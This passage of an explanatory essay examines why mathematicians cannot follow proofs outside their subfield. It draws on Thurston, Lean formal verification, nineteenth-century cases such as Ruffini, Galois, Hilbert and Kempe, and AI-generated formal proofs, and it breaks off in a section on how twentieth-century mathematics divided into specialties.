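# Why mathematicians often cannot follow results outside their own subfield, and whether AI proofs make this a new problem

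## What it takes to follow a proof in another subfield

Most research mathematicians cannot follow a new proof from outside their own subfield, even if they care about the result and have a free week to spend on it. The question of why, and whether AI proofs make this a new problem, became urgent in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that no paper in English came with it. Mathematicians certified the code as correct a day later (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial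 College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved, and a proof is an argument that leads to it from axioms and earlier theorems. The people who can judge the argument mostly belong to one subfield, a group of mathematicians who can read each other's papers because they share problems, techniques and much unwritten background. When a journal receives a proof, its editors look within the subfield for one or more experts, called referees, to judge it before publication. Everyone else takes the result on trust. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, treats this as ordinary practice. It says that mathematicians borrow tools from areas beyond their expertise, but that proof is distinctive because in principle anyone can go back and check it without trusting anybody. In practice,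 most mathematicians would have to learn another subfield before they could check most proofs.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Checking a proof means establishing that each step follows from what came before. A reader understands the proof when they grasp its main ideas well enough to explain them, shorten the proof or use the ideas elsewhere. A patient reader can work through forty pages of calculation, find no mistake, and still not know why the theorem is true.

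Peter Scholze, a German mathematician, finished a proof based on his own ideas and was still not certain that it was right. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he said it had so many moving parts that he could not tell how far each one shifted when he changed a parameter. He asked Buzzard whether a computer could check the proof, and a computer later confirmed it.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the American topologist William Thurston (1993) thought that the difference between checking and understanding explained an earlier dispute over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. According to Thurston, people had little doubt about the theorem or the proof, but they wanted to understand the result, and a very large computation did not help them do so.

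In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) divides the life of a proof into stages. Mathematicians find a proof, verify it, and explain it. Others then digest it, which means that they simplify it and absorb it into their own work. Eventually it may reach the textbooks, often in a different form. In August 2026 Tao warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

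Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, a study of how philosophers and teachers quote mathematicians, point out that a printed proof always leaves things out and is best regarded as a series of instructions from which readers build their own argument. For a reader who cannot supply a missing step, the proof has a gap. The author may have omitted the step because every specialist knows it, or the step may be wrong, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. Because a paper can be clear to a few dozen people and opaque to all other mathematicians, it makes little sense to call a proof opaque without naming the readers who cannot follow it with reasonable effort.

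### What a proof assistant does

A computer can take over the checking if someone first writes the proof in a language that a program can read, which makes it a formal proof. Mathematicians also use "formal" for the careful style of a journal article, and Hanna and Larvor show that the two senses were confused in the debate to which Thurston was contributing. In the logician's sense, each line of a formal proof is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier lines by a stated rule, so no step relies on intuition or on what everybody in the subfield knows.

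Mathematicians write and check such proofs with software called a proof assistant, mostly one named Lean. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A user writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem, and then the proof. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step against the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Users don't have to start from the axioms each time, because they can cite results such as a standard inequality from Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Hales puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code.

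The kernel cannot check whether the user stated the right theorem. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to read claims that Lean has checked something. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any solution of *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* in positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look correct. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the lines because they form a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of that statement.

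A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which can take a lot of work. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because the library does not yet contain the necessary definitions. The remaining tests, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, are more mechanical: the code has to compile, the theorem it proves has to be the one announced, and the proof must not exploit a flaw in the kernel.

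These tests can take so little effort because none of them requires anyone to understand an idea in the proof. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes taking a Lean course in which he believes he was the worst student. He estimates that about ten hours of class time taught him enough to check with confidence that AI-written Lean versions of his own research papers were correct. An outsider would not get far in understanding the papers themselves in ten hours.

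### Inside a subfield and outside it

Thurston's essay is the best-known account of why mathematicians often cannot follow results outside their own subfield. He wrote that mathematicians within a subfield share ideas very quickly. When someone proves a significant theorem, one specialist can often explain the solution to another in a few minutes. Members of the subfield can follow the same proof in an hour-long talk, or read and understand it as a 15- or 20-page paper in a few hours or perhaps days.

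Surprisingly, the most detailed version takes the longest to absorb. Thurston explains that two people at a blackboard use much more than mathematical language. They draw, gesture and make sound effects, and the listener can interrupt, so they can focus on whatever is causing trouble. Speakers are more formal in front of an audience. In a paper, the author translates ideas into symbols and logic, which each reader has to translate back into ideas.

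The same channels fail outside the subfield. Thurston writes that most of the audience at an average colloquium, a talk for a whole mathematics department, gets little of value from it. He imagines them getting lost within five minutes and sitting silently through the other fifty-five, after which the few people close to the speaker's field ask a question or two to avoid embarrassment. In his experience, professional mathematicians give up on even the basic concepts of neighbouring subfields unless they encountered those concepts as graduate students.

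One reason mathematicians struggle to follow proofs in another subfield is that much of what its specialists know is not written down. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston found that papers relied on theorems and techniques that everyone in the area accepted, some of which had no known written source. Specialists also knew that some published theorems were false. He was suspicious until he found that he could ask people for an explanation, and they would give one or send him to someone who could. An outsider can read the same papers but doesn't have these people to ask.

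Outsiders also struggle because they can't skim a proof the way insiders do. When Thurston read a paper in an area he knew, he looked over several paragraphs of formulas, recognised them as the standard way to express a certain idea, and moved on. He compares this to getting a new toaster with a 16-page manual. People who already understand toasters plug it in and see if it works. Someone who doesn't know the area has to read the formulas line by line, and may well be misled about which lines matter.

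Thurston thought that people are very good at taking in visual information but bad at turning a spatial idea in their heads back into an image on the page. Mathematicians therefore have more and better figures in their heads than in their papers. Readers get the part that is easy to put into symbols, and over the years newcomers who learn from the written record tend to mistake the symbols for the subject.

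In 1980, William Thurston presented his work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces at a summer workshop at Bowdoin College attended by topologists, analysts and others. He could explain parts of the proof to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts would have needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. For other parts, the reverse was true. Many other parts should have taken two minutes, but nobody there could absorb them in less than an hour. Since the proof was the same for everyone, the difference must have come from the listeners' backgrounds.

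Hanna and Larvor advise caution about relying on a single mathematician's recollections. Thurston was answering an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, as Hanna and Larvor put it, effectively accused him of claiming honours he did not deserve, by presenting as proved what he had only sketched. He therefore had an interest in showing that a community must learn new ideas before it can check them. He also said that he was speaking from geometric areas, and that in more algebraic ones the documents may come closer to carrying the life of the field. The minutes and hours he gives are untimed impressions. He called formal proofs out of reach and mostly irrelevant for the present, but Hanna and Larvor answer that this is no longer true, if it ever was. However, his description of the silent colloquium audience does not depend on his dispute with Jaffe and Quinn, and anyone in a mathematics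 department can observe the behaviour he describes.

### The derivative, described twice

Thurston used the derivative, which every calculus student learns, to show how differently people can think about one object. He lists seven ways to think of it, including as the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, and what one sees when looking at a curve under stronger and stronger microscopes. He stresses that these are ways of thinking, not rival definitions, and that the differences start to disappear once each is written out precisely. He then skips to item 37, where the derivative of a function *f* on a domain *D* is the "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle" that gives the connection form for a certain flat connection on the product of *D* with the real line. That connection is the only flat one that makes the graph of *f* parallel.

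Thurston does not elaborate, but a simple example shows that the two descriptions agree. The graph of *f*(*x*) = *x*² is a parabola. A ruler laid tangent to the curve at *x* = 3 has slope 6, and at a general point the slope is 2*x*.

Item 37 can be explained with the same parabola if we think of the plane as a row of vertical lines, one over each point of the horizontal axis. This row of lines is the "bundle". A connection is a rule for what counts as staying level when moving from one line to the next. At each *x*, it fixes how far one must climb per unit of sideways travel. Under the usual rule the climb is zero, so horizontal lines are level. We instead choose the rule under which the parabola counts as level, which is what "parallel" means here. Near *x* = 3 the parabola climbs 6 units for each unit sideways, so the rule there is to climb 6, and at a general point it is to climb 2*x*.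 The connection form is this rule written as 2*x* d*x*, where 2*x* is again the slope of the tangent.

The other words add little in this case. A section of the cotangent bundle is a choice of one such rate at every point. "Flat" and "Lagrangian" both mean that the rates fit together, so that a traveller who goes round a small loop returns to the starting height. This condition always holds here because there is only one direction to travel in.

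A competent mathematician may fail to recognise the derivative in this. Bundles and connections are everyday vocabulary in differential geometry, but a specialist in, say, combinatorics can have a distinguished career without them. As Thurston put it, "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation". Looking up the definitions helps less than one would hope, because the reasoning above assumed that the rule is the same at every height on a given vertical line. Geometers read that assumption into "ℝ-bundle" without noticing. Under another common convention, the rule changes in proportion to the height, and a careful reader who had learned that one would get −2/*x* for the parabola, which is not its derivative and is undefined at *x* = 0. Thurston's sentence is correct, but it depends on a convention he had no reason to spell out for the people he normally talked to. They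 find his description useful because it carries over to curved spaces where there is no obvious way to compare heights at different points.

### Four sources of opacity

Readers who lack the prerequisites cannot follow item 37. A proof can also be hard to follow because it is too long, is badly written or too brief, or was not meant for human readers. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

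Mathematicians from other subfields cannot follow a proof when they lack prerequisites that the specialists have. Thurston's experience suggests that writing out the proof in more detail helps them surprisingly little. He wrote some papers containing the substantive parts of the proof for his work on three-dimensional spaces, and got almost no feedback on them. He also sent out notes that explained the background and his way of thinking, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Readers still found the notes difficult, and told him of seminars that had spent three weeks on the details of one section. But years later, quite a number of mathematicians had a working command of the concepts. People who know several subfields can also help as interpreters, but Thurston noticed that a speaker who sees one or two of them nodding in the front row may forget about everybody else.

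Length, unlike unfamiliar ideas, is an obstacle for specialists too. A proof may use only familiar ideas and still not be surveyable, meaning that no one person can take it in and check it as a whole. Readers can divide the work among themselves, or someone can look for a shorter proof. Taylor says that a typical paper of more than 100 pages in his area, partial differential equations, has five or six largely independent parts that must all fit together at the end. He has Lean verify parts along the way as "checkpoints", so that he can take more risks with the rest. This removes the worry about a hidden mistake, but readers who want to understand the paper still have to read it at its full length.

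The shortest proof that Hanna and Larvor know of consists of the words "diagram chase". To someone trained in the area this is a complete instruction: follow the arrows in the diagram and confirm that different routes give the same result. To a beginner it is close to nothing. Compressed writing of this kind mainly hurts newcomers and those readers from nearby areas who have most of the background but no access to the author. Specialists get through it, at a cost in time. Thurston blamed his own early papers on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, for part of the damage to that subfield. The papers recorded his conclusions and said little about the background, and he scattered remarks through them, such as one about a "helical wobble", that stayed mysterious to most readers. Graduate students stopped entering the area, partly because the key proofs were so hard to learn.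 (He gives another reason as well, that people thought he was leaving them nothing to prove.)

The obvious solution is better writing or, failing that, a conversation with the author. But struggling through a difficult paper can be worthwhile. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He says that working through such texts taught him how Bourgain thought, and that he eventually sought out Bourgain's papers.

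Nobody can follow a proof written for a machine, including specialists in the subject and experts in Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, its AI model, had produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, compares this with the 129-page version for human readers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in length, because Andrew Wiles, who wrote the paper, could cite decades of earlier work, while a Lean proof can cite only Mathlib and what its own files prove. But no one is going to read 13 million lines, and the lines that contain an idea look much like the ones that do bookkeeping.

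Pruning a proof helps a little. Hales reports that an AI-generated proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000, which is still far too long for anyone to follow. Human readers need someone to recover the main ideas and explain them in ordinary mathematical prose.

The Lean language itself does not cause this difficulty, since people write and curate Mathlib for other people to use. Taylor thinks that formalising a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because it requires finding the most effective statement and the most efficient proof. He uses AI-written Lean to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. Anyone who opens such a file can at least know before reading it that the proof holds. The graduate students who read Thurston's papers on foliations did not know this in advance, although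 they could ask Thurston.

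## Before 1900: proofs that leading mathematicians could not or would not read

The leading mathematicians of the nineteenth century worked in more areas of mathematics than most mathematicians do today, and they were few enough to write to one another directly. Yet they failed to follow some of the most important proofs of their time, including some on questions they had studied for years. They also accepted a short, readable proof of the four-colour theorem that turned out to be wrong.

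### Ruffini, Abel and the quintic

The quadratic formula solves equations "by radicals", which means it calculates the solutions from the coefficients using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and taking roots. By 1540 Italian mathematicians had similar formulas for equations of degree three and four. *Unknown Quantity* (2006), a history of algebra, reports that for almost all of the eighteenth century people believed there was a formula for the quintic, the general equation of degree five.

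In 1799 Paolo Ruffini, who taught mathematics and practised medicine in Modena, published a proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The proof was about 500 pages long. According to MacTutor's *Paolo Ruffini*, he had time for the project because he had lost his professorship after refusing, on religious grounds, to swear allegiance to Napoleon's new republic.

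Ruffini studied how rearranging an equation's roots changes an expression containing them. For example, if the quadratic *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 has roots *r* and *s*, the radical in its formula, √(*b*² − 4*c*), is either *r* − *s* or *s* − *r*. Swapping the roots turns one into the other, so the expression takes two values. Five roots have 120 arrangements, and Sørensen explains in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel* (2010) that Ruffini worked through a long list of cases to show that no expression in five roots takes exactly 3, 4 or 8 values. He then supposed that a formula for the quintic existed and looked at its first two radicals. The first had to be a square root and the next a cube root, and he ruled out that combination case by case as well.

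The proof had a gap. It works only if every radical in the formula is a rational expression in the roots of the equation (one that uses only the four operations of arithmetic), just as √(*b*² − 4*c*) equals *r* − *s*. Ruffini could not learn anything about other radicals by rearranging the roots. He correctly assumed that every radical in the formula is of this kind, but his book did not prove it.

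Nobody seems to have told Ruffini about the gap, because hardly anyone engaged with the proof. He had built it on the work of Joseph-Louis Lagrange, the leading authority on equations at the time. He sent Lagrange two copies of the book and wrote again in 1802, but never got an answer. Gianfrancesco Malfatti, who thought he had solved the quintic himself, raised an objection that MacTutor attributes to a misunderstanding. When Ruffini asked the Institute in Paris for a verdict, it appointed Lagrange and two others, and Ruffini heard that Lagrange had found little in the work worth his attention. The Royal Society in London replied that it did not approve particular pieces of work but was quite sure that this one proved what Ruffini claimed.

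Ruffini was prominent in Italy. He became rector of his university in 1814 and, as Cattelani Degani (2012) records, president of the Italian Society of Sciences two years later. He also kept rewriting the proof, and Sørensen counts five versions. A friend, Pietro Abbati, replaced much of the casework with general arguments, and the last version, from 1813, is short enough to summarise in four steps. Mathematicians outside Italy still ignored it, so the 500 pages can't be the whole explanation. The method of permuting roots was unfamiliar to them, and most still hoped for a formula.

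Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who had worked on permutations himself, was the exception. In 1821 he wrote to Ruffini that the memoir completely proved the result. His praise was generous, but it means Ruffini's best-qualified reader either missed the gap in the proof or thought it too obvious to mention.

Niels Henrik Abel, a young Norwegian, published his own proof in 1824. He had at first believed he had found a formula. *Abel Answers* (Rice, 2025) describes how he discovered his mistake after the Danish mathematician Ferdinand Degen asked him for a worked example, and then began trying to prove that no formula exists. He paid to have the proof printed as a six-page booklet, which he meant to use as a kind of business card. Abel almost certainly knew nothing of Ruffini's work at the time, and he proved the statement about radicals that Ruffini had assumed. When he later came across Ruffini's memoir,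 he found it so complicated that he could hardly judge whether the reasoning was valid.

Abel's six-page proof did badly, as the 500-page one had. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had written in 1801 that the problem was probably impossible, received his copy with little enthusiasm. In Berlin, August Crelle and his circle had trouble following the argument, so Abel wrote a longer version, which Crelle printed in the first issue of his new journal in 1826. One reader of that version, Edmund Külp, got stuck on a misprint and wrote to Abel for help. Abel replied with a different and clearer argument for one of the hardest steps, but never published it. In January 1829, a few months before Abel died, Adrien-Marie Legendre urged him to publish his theory of equations, apparently unaware that the impossibility proof had been in print for years.

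Abel's proof also contained a mistake. The Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton worked through it in the 1830s and found that Abel had misclassified certain algebraic expressions, which made it hard to tell whether the rest of the proof was sound. He also thought the argument Külp had asked about was obscure. Hamilton never doubted the theorem, and he supplied new arguments for both steps, but his version was also hard to follow. In 1869 Leo Königsberger showed that a small change to Abel's classification was enough to fix the mistake.

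By then most mathematicians had long accepted the result. According to Sørensen, the proof soon gained a reputation for rigour, helped by Crelle's journal and by an annotated edition of Abel's works that Abel's former teacher, Bernt Holmboe, published in 1839. Holmboe said he had to supply many arguments that almost all readers would otherwise find difficult. Expectations had also changed. MacTutor cites the historian Raymond Ayoub, who thinks that between about 1800 and 1820 mathematicians moved from trying to solve the quintic to trying to prove that this was impossible. A few people never accepted it, including George Jerrard, who was still announcing a general method of solution in 1858, two decades after Hamilton had refuted him.

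### The Academy's report on Galois

Abel had shown that no general formula solves every quintic by radicals, but some quintics, such as *x*⁵ = 2, can be solved that way. Évariste Galois wanted a general theory of which equations can. In January 1831, aged 19, he sent a memoir to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. It was his third attempt, and the Academy had lost the previous manuscript.

The memoir's best-known theorem concerns equations of prime degree that cannot be split into equations of lower degree with rational coefficients. Such an equation is solvable by radicals exactly when any two of its roots determine all the others by rational operations. The equation *x*⁵ = 2 meets this condition. If *p* and *q* are any two of its roots and *u* = *q*/*p*, the other roots are *pu*², *pu*³ and *pu*⁴.

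Siméon Denis Poisson and Sylvestre Lacroix examined the memoir, and the Academy adopted their report on 4 July 1831. *The Mathematical Writings* (Neumann, 2015) prints the report in full. Poisson and Lacroix wrote that they had made every effort to understand the proof, but the reasoning was "neither clear enough nor well enough developed" for them to judge whether it was correct. They suggested that Galois publish the whole theory, since its parts might be easier to understand together. They also objected that the theorem would be of little help even if it was true, because its condition was about the roots of an equation, which are what one is trying to find. They expected a condition that one could check from the coefficients.

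Neumann calls the report "a model of good refereeing", although later writers have often treated it as a scandal. He quotes the twentieth-century algebraist Jacques Tits, who said that he might well have reached the same verdict on the memoir as it stood. The manuscript supports their view. In the copy that Poisson and Lacroix read, one of the four opening lemmas had at most a one-line justification. Galois added a proof in the margin only in May 1832, on the night before the duel that killed him. Poisson pencilled next to another lemma that its proof was insufficient but that the result followed from a passage in Lagrange, so he was reading closely and supplying missing steps where he could.

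The Academy did not single Galois out. Ehrhardt (2011), in *Évariste Galois and the Social Time of Mathematics*, finds that it usually left manuscripts from unknown authors unanswered, so even a negative report was a sign of interest. It also ignored or rejected the first submissions of Charles Sturm and Joseph Liouville, who both went on to distinguished careers.

Galois took the report as an insult. In a preface he wrote in prison, where he was held for his republican politics, he complained that Poisson had merely said he had not understood the memoir (*Évariste Galois' Preface written in Sainte Pélagie*). Galois also listed ways he could have made his work look more respectable, such as surrounding each proposition with particular examples, and said he had chosen none of them. He corrected the manuscript but never rewrote it for the readers he had.

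After Galois died, a friend published the letter in which he had summarised his discoveries, but nobody took notice. Liouville studied the papers in 1843 at the request of Galois's friends. He agreed with the referees that the memoir was obscure, and blamed Galois's exaggerated desire for brevity. But once he had filled in what he called minor gaps, he saw that the method was correct. *Joseph Liouville's 'Mathematical Works Of Évariste Galois'* (Sawilowsky and Cuzzocrea, 2005) translates the notice in which he describes his pleasure at that moment. Liouville printed the memoir in his own journal in 1846, without the commentary he had promised.

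Two competent referees had failed to follow the memoir in a few months, and even after its publication in 1846 the best algebraists in France needed a generation to understand it. Joseph Serret had heard Liouville lecture on it, but admitted in his 1849 algebra textbook that he had not fully understood it. He gave a proper account in the 1866 edition. Four years later Camille Jordan published a 667-page treatise that he described as only a commentary on Galois. The historian René Taton, in *Présence d'Évariste Galois* (1982), a collection from APMEP, the French mathematics teachers' association, likewise dates the memoir's full appreciation to about twenty years after its publication.

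### Hilbert's proof without a list

The obstacle was different for David Hilbert's finiteness theorem of 1888 to 1890. The leading expert on the subject could follow what Hilbert had proved but was dissatisfied with how he had proved it.

The theorem is about invariants, which are expressions in the coefficients of a polynomial that keep their value under certain changes of variable. For example, replacing *x* by *x* + *ty* in *ax*² + *bxy* + *cy*² changes the coefficients to *a*, *b* + 2*at* and *c* + *bt* + *at*², but *b*² − 4*ac* keeps its value because every term containing *t* cancels. Polynomials of higher degree have many invariants, and the question was whether all of them can be built from a finite list by adding and multiplying. Paul Gordan proved in 1868 that they can when there are two variables. His proof was a long calculation that also showed how to find the list. For the next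 twenty years he and others tried to extend the calculation to more variables, but succeeded only in special cases.

Hilbert settled the question for any number of variables, with almost no calculation. His main step was to prove that any infinite sequence of polynomials in a fixed number of variables contains finitely many that generate the rest, meaning that every polynomial in the sequence is a sum of multiples of those few. The simplest case is a sequence of powers of a single variable, such as *x*⁹, *x*⁷, *x*¹², … One of these powers has the smallest exponent, and all the others are multiples of it, so it generates the whole sequence. This proves that such a power exists but doesn't show how to find it, because someone checking the terms one at a time can never be sure that a smaller exponent isn't still to come.

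Hilbert's proof was an existence proof without a construction. Such a proof shows that something exists, usually by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it doesn't, but gives no method for producing an example. His theorem guaranteed a finite list of invariants, but the proof did not show how to find the list for a particular polynomial.

In 1890, Felix Klein, who edited the journal *Mathematische Annalen*, asked Gordan for his opinion of the full paper. Gordan accepted that the results were correct and important, but objected that Hilbert had made the argument clear to himself without setting it out properly for other people. Hilbert refused to change anything unless someone could point to an error, and Klein printed the paper as it was.

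Most mathematicians know this episode through a remark attributed to Gordan: "This is not mathematics, it is theology." There is no known record of the remark from the time. It appears in a 1914 obituary of Gordan by his colleague Max Noether, more than twenty years after the event, and may have been a joke or even a compliment. Gordan published a simpler proof of Hilbert's theorem within a few years, which does not fit the story of an old man who rejected the new methods. His complaint had also been reasonable, and in 1893 Hilbert published a second approach that gave, in principle, a way to find the invariants in a finite number of steps. The dispute was over in about five years, far sooner than in Ruffini's case or Galois's.

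### Kempe's readable mistake

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and capable mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. William Story, an editor of the *American Journal of Mathematics*, where the paper appeared, read it carefully enough to add a note tidying up some special cases. Mathematicians had no trouble reading the proof, and they accepted it for eleven years.

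Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set that country aside and supposed that four colours were enough for the rest of the map. If the country's neighbours use at most three colours, it can take a fourth. The harder cases are those where the neighbours use all four.

The argument is correct when the country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. The countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by crossing only red and blue countries form what is now called a Kempe chain. If the chain does not include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it keeps the colouring valid and turns the red neighbour blue, which frees red. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow in the green–yellow chain that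 starts at the green neighbour then frees green.

With five neighbours, one colour occurs twice, for example in the order red, green, red, blue, yellow. If the green neighbour has no green–blue chain to the blue one, or no green–yellow chain to the yellow one, a single swap frees green as before. Otherwise both chains exist, and Kempe used them to remove both reds. The green–blue chain separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so he swapped red and yellow in the red–yellow chain that starts at that red neighbour. The green–yellow chain separates the first red neighbour from the blue one, so he swapped red and blue in the red–blue chain that starts there.

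Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed in 1890 that this fails. Each swap is safe on its own. But the two walls can cross, because both contain green countries, and then the first swap may turn part of the green–yellow wall red, although the second swap relies on that wall. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which the two swaps together leave a pair of neighbouring countries both red. Four colours are still enough for his map, so it refuted the proof but left the theorem open. Heawood also noticed that with five colours a single swap is always enough, which gave him a correct proof that five colours suffice. Kempe told the London Mathematical Society that he could not repair the argument, and nobody proved the theorem until 1976, when a proof was completed with the help of a computer.

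The mistake is easy to miss because each sentence of the argument is true on its own. To find it, readers had to ask whether two permissible steps could be taken together, and a clear paper with a believable conclusion gave them little reason to ask. Ruffini's readers, by contrast, had neglected a nearly complete proof of a true theorem, so how hard a proof was to read was a poor guide to whether it was right.

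### Why the experts struggled

The readers in these cases were specialists in the relevant problem or close to it, so modern specialisation can't explain these failures. Lagrange had more or less founded the theory that Ruffini used, and nobody knew more about invariants than Gordan. Thurston's colloquium audiences, by contrast, lacked background that other people in the building had. Galois's memoir required background that only he had at the time, so all its readers were outsiders.

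The readers also wanted a different kind of answer from the one they were offered. Ruffini's contemporaries wanted a formula, Poisson and Lacroix wanted a test on the coefficients, and Gordan wanted a list of invariants. A mathematician offered something else has to be persuaded of its value before he will spend weeks on the details. Kempe, by contrast, offered his readers the answer they had hoped for, by a method they could picture.

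The main difference from today is that few people decided whether a proof reached other mathematicians. Most journals did not routinely send papers to outside experts, a practice that became standard only in the twentieth century. Crelle largely decided for himself what to print, and a book like Ruffini's needed no expert's approval. The Academy appointed examiners but let many submissions lapse. One influential person could therefore leave a proof in obscurity, as Lagrange did by not replying, or rescue it, as Liouville did by studying Galois's papers after his death. The work was hard, but there was little enough of it that one determined reader could get through all of Galois's mathematics, or even Ruffini's 500 pages, and tell everyone else whether it was correct.

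## The twentieth century: how mathematics divided into specialties

In August 1900, at a congress in Paris, David Hilbert gave a lecture on problems for the coming century. The published version has 23, ranging from logic and number theory to the foundations of physics, and Hilbert himself worked on many of these subjects. Henri Poincaré, his French contemporary, worked on at least as wide a range, from the motion of the planets to topology, which he did more than anyone to found. Near the end of the lecture, Hilbert asked whether mathematics would go the way of other sciences and split into branches whose experts hardly understand one another. He thought it would not, arguing that every real advance brings simpler methods, which make older theories easier to understand and let mathematicians discard the complicated versions.

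Mathematicians have simplified older work. A university course now covers in a few weeks the theory of Galois, which took the best algebraists in France a generation to absorb. But new mathematics arrived faster than people could simplify the old. Subjects such as functional analysis and algebraic topology developed their own languages, and universities hired many more mathematicians after the Second World War. Probably nobody since Hilbert and Poincaré has had a working knowledge of all of mathematics.

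### Counting papers and classes

*Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) uses the American Mathematical Society's database to trace the publications of American mathematicians from 1940 to 2009. Borjas and Doran count 330,370 papers in the 52 years up to 1991 and 381,127 in the 18 years after, so the yearly average rose from about 6,400 to about 21,000. The true increase was probably somewhat smaller, because the data list a joint paper once for each author and joint papers became more common.

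More recent figures come from arXiv, a website where authors post papers before journal review. *Article statistics for 2001* lists 3,463 new mathematics papers, and *Article statistics for 2024* lists 43,442, more than twelve times as many. Part of this growth comes from more mathematicians posting their papers there. Still, the daily list for 13 March 2026, *Mathematics* (2026), has 176 new papers, and a reader who gave each one ten minutes would need about 29 hours. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in all subjects in October 2026, even though the site had introduced a cap to limit low-quality AI-generated papers.

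Mathematicians search this literature using the subject codes in Mathematical Reviews and zbMATH's *Mathematics Subject Classification 2020 (MSC2020)*. It has 63 two-digit classes, 529 three-digit classes and 6,022 five-digit classes. (Dunne and Hulek's announcement, *Mathematics Subject Classification 2020* (2020), gives 6,006 five-digit classes.) For example, class 14 is algebraic geometry, 14Q is its computational side, and 14Q30 is computational real algebraic geometry.

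The 6,022 codes are labels for finding papers, so their number doesn't measure how many groups of mathematicians can't follow one another. The 2020 revision added 486 five-digit classes and retired 113, and some of the new ones are just for research data or computational methods within an existing area. Three older classes cover the control of flow in three kinds of fluid, and an expert in one of them can probably read papers in the other two. Some classes also group together people who can't follow one another's work. All of number theory is one two-digit class, for example, although people who estimate how the primes are distributed often can't follow colleagues who study the arithmetic of curves.

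The number of papers is a slightly better guide, since it limits how much of the literature anyone can read. But a mathematician could ignore 99% of the literature and still follow any given paper in it. Finding out whether there are real barriers to understanding requires looking at what mathematicians do when there is more to know.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that each generation of researchers has more to learn than the last, because researchers must learn what is already known about a subject before they can add to it. Newcomers can train for longer or learn a narrower part of the subject. If they narrow, each of them can do less alone, so they rely more on teams. For example, a student can master two topics in six years if each takes three. Once each topic takes six years,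 the student must either train for twelve or choose one and find a partner who knows the other.

*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) lists the trends that Jones found in support of his argument. Papers and patents have more authors than they used to, Nobel laureates are older when they do their prize-winning work, inventors are older at their first invention, and people switch fields less often. Teams have grown in mathematics too. According to a count by Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi that the paper quotes, the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% over the second half of the twentieth century, and the average number of authors rose from 1.22 to 1.84.

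But travel and communication also became cheaper, and customs about who counts as an author may have shifted. *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that slower progress shows that something is getting harder, but that the cause could be badly designed institutions. Hilbert's point also counts against Jones. If each generation simplifies what it inherits, the amount to learn need not grow as fast as the number of papers.

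### What happened when the Soviet results came out

One way to separate these explanations would be to compare subfields where the frontier suddenly jumped with subfields where it didn't. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to providing that comparison. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but the government restricted their travel and foreign publication, and few people elsewhere read Russian. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer to a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Then he asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, who told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

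Agrawal and colleagues ranked 33 subfields of pure mathematics by how much Soviet authors had contributed to them before the Soviet Union collapsed. They mainly compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (commutative algebra, manifolds and geometry) across 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010. They left out papers with a Soviet author so that the results would not simply reflect the new freedom to collaborate with Soviet colleagues.

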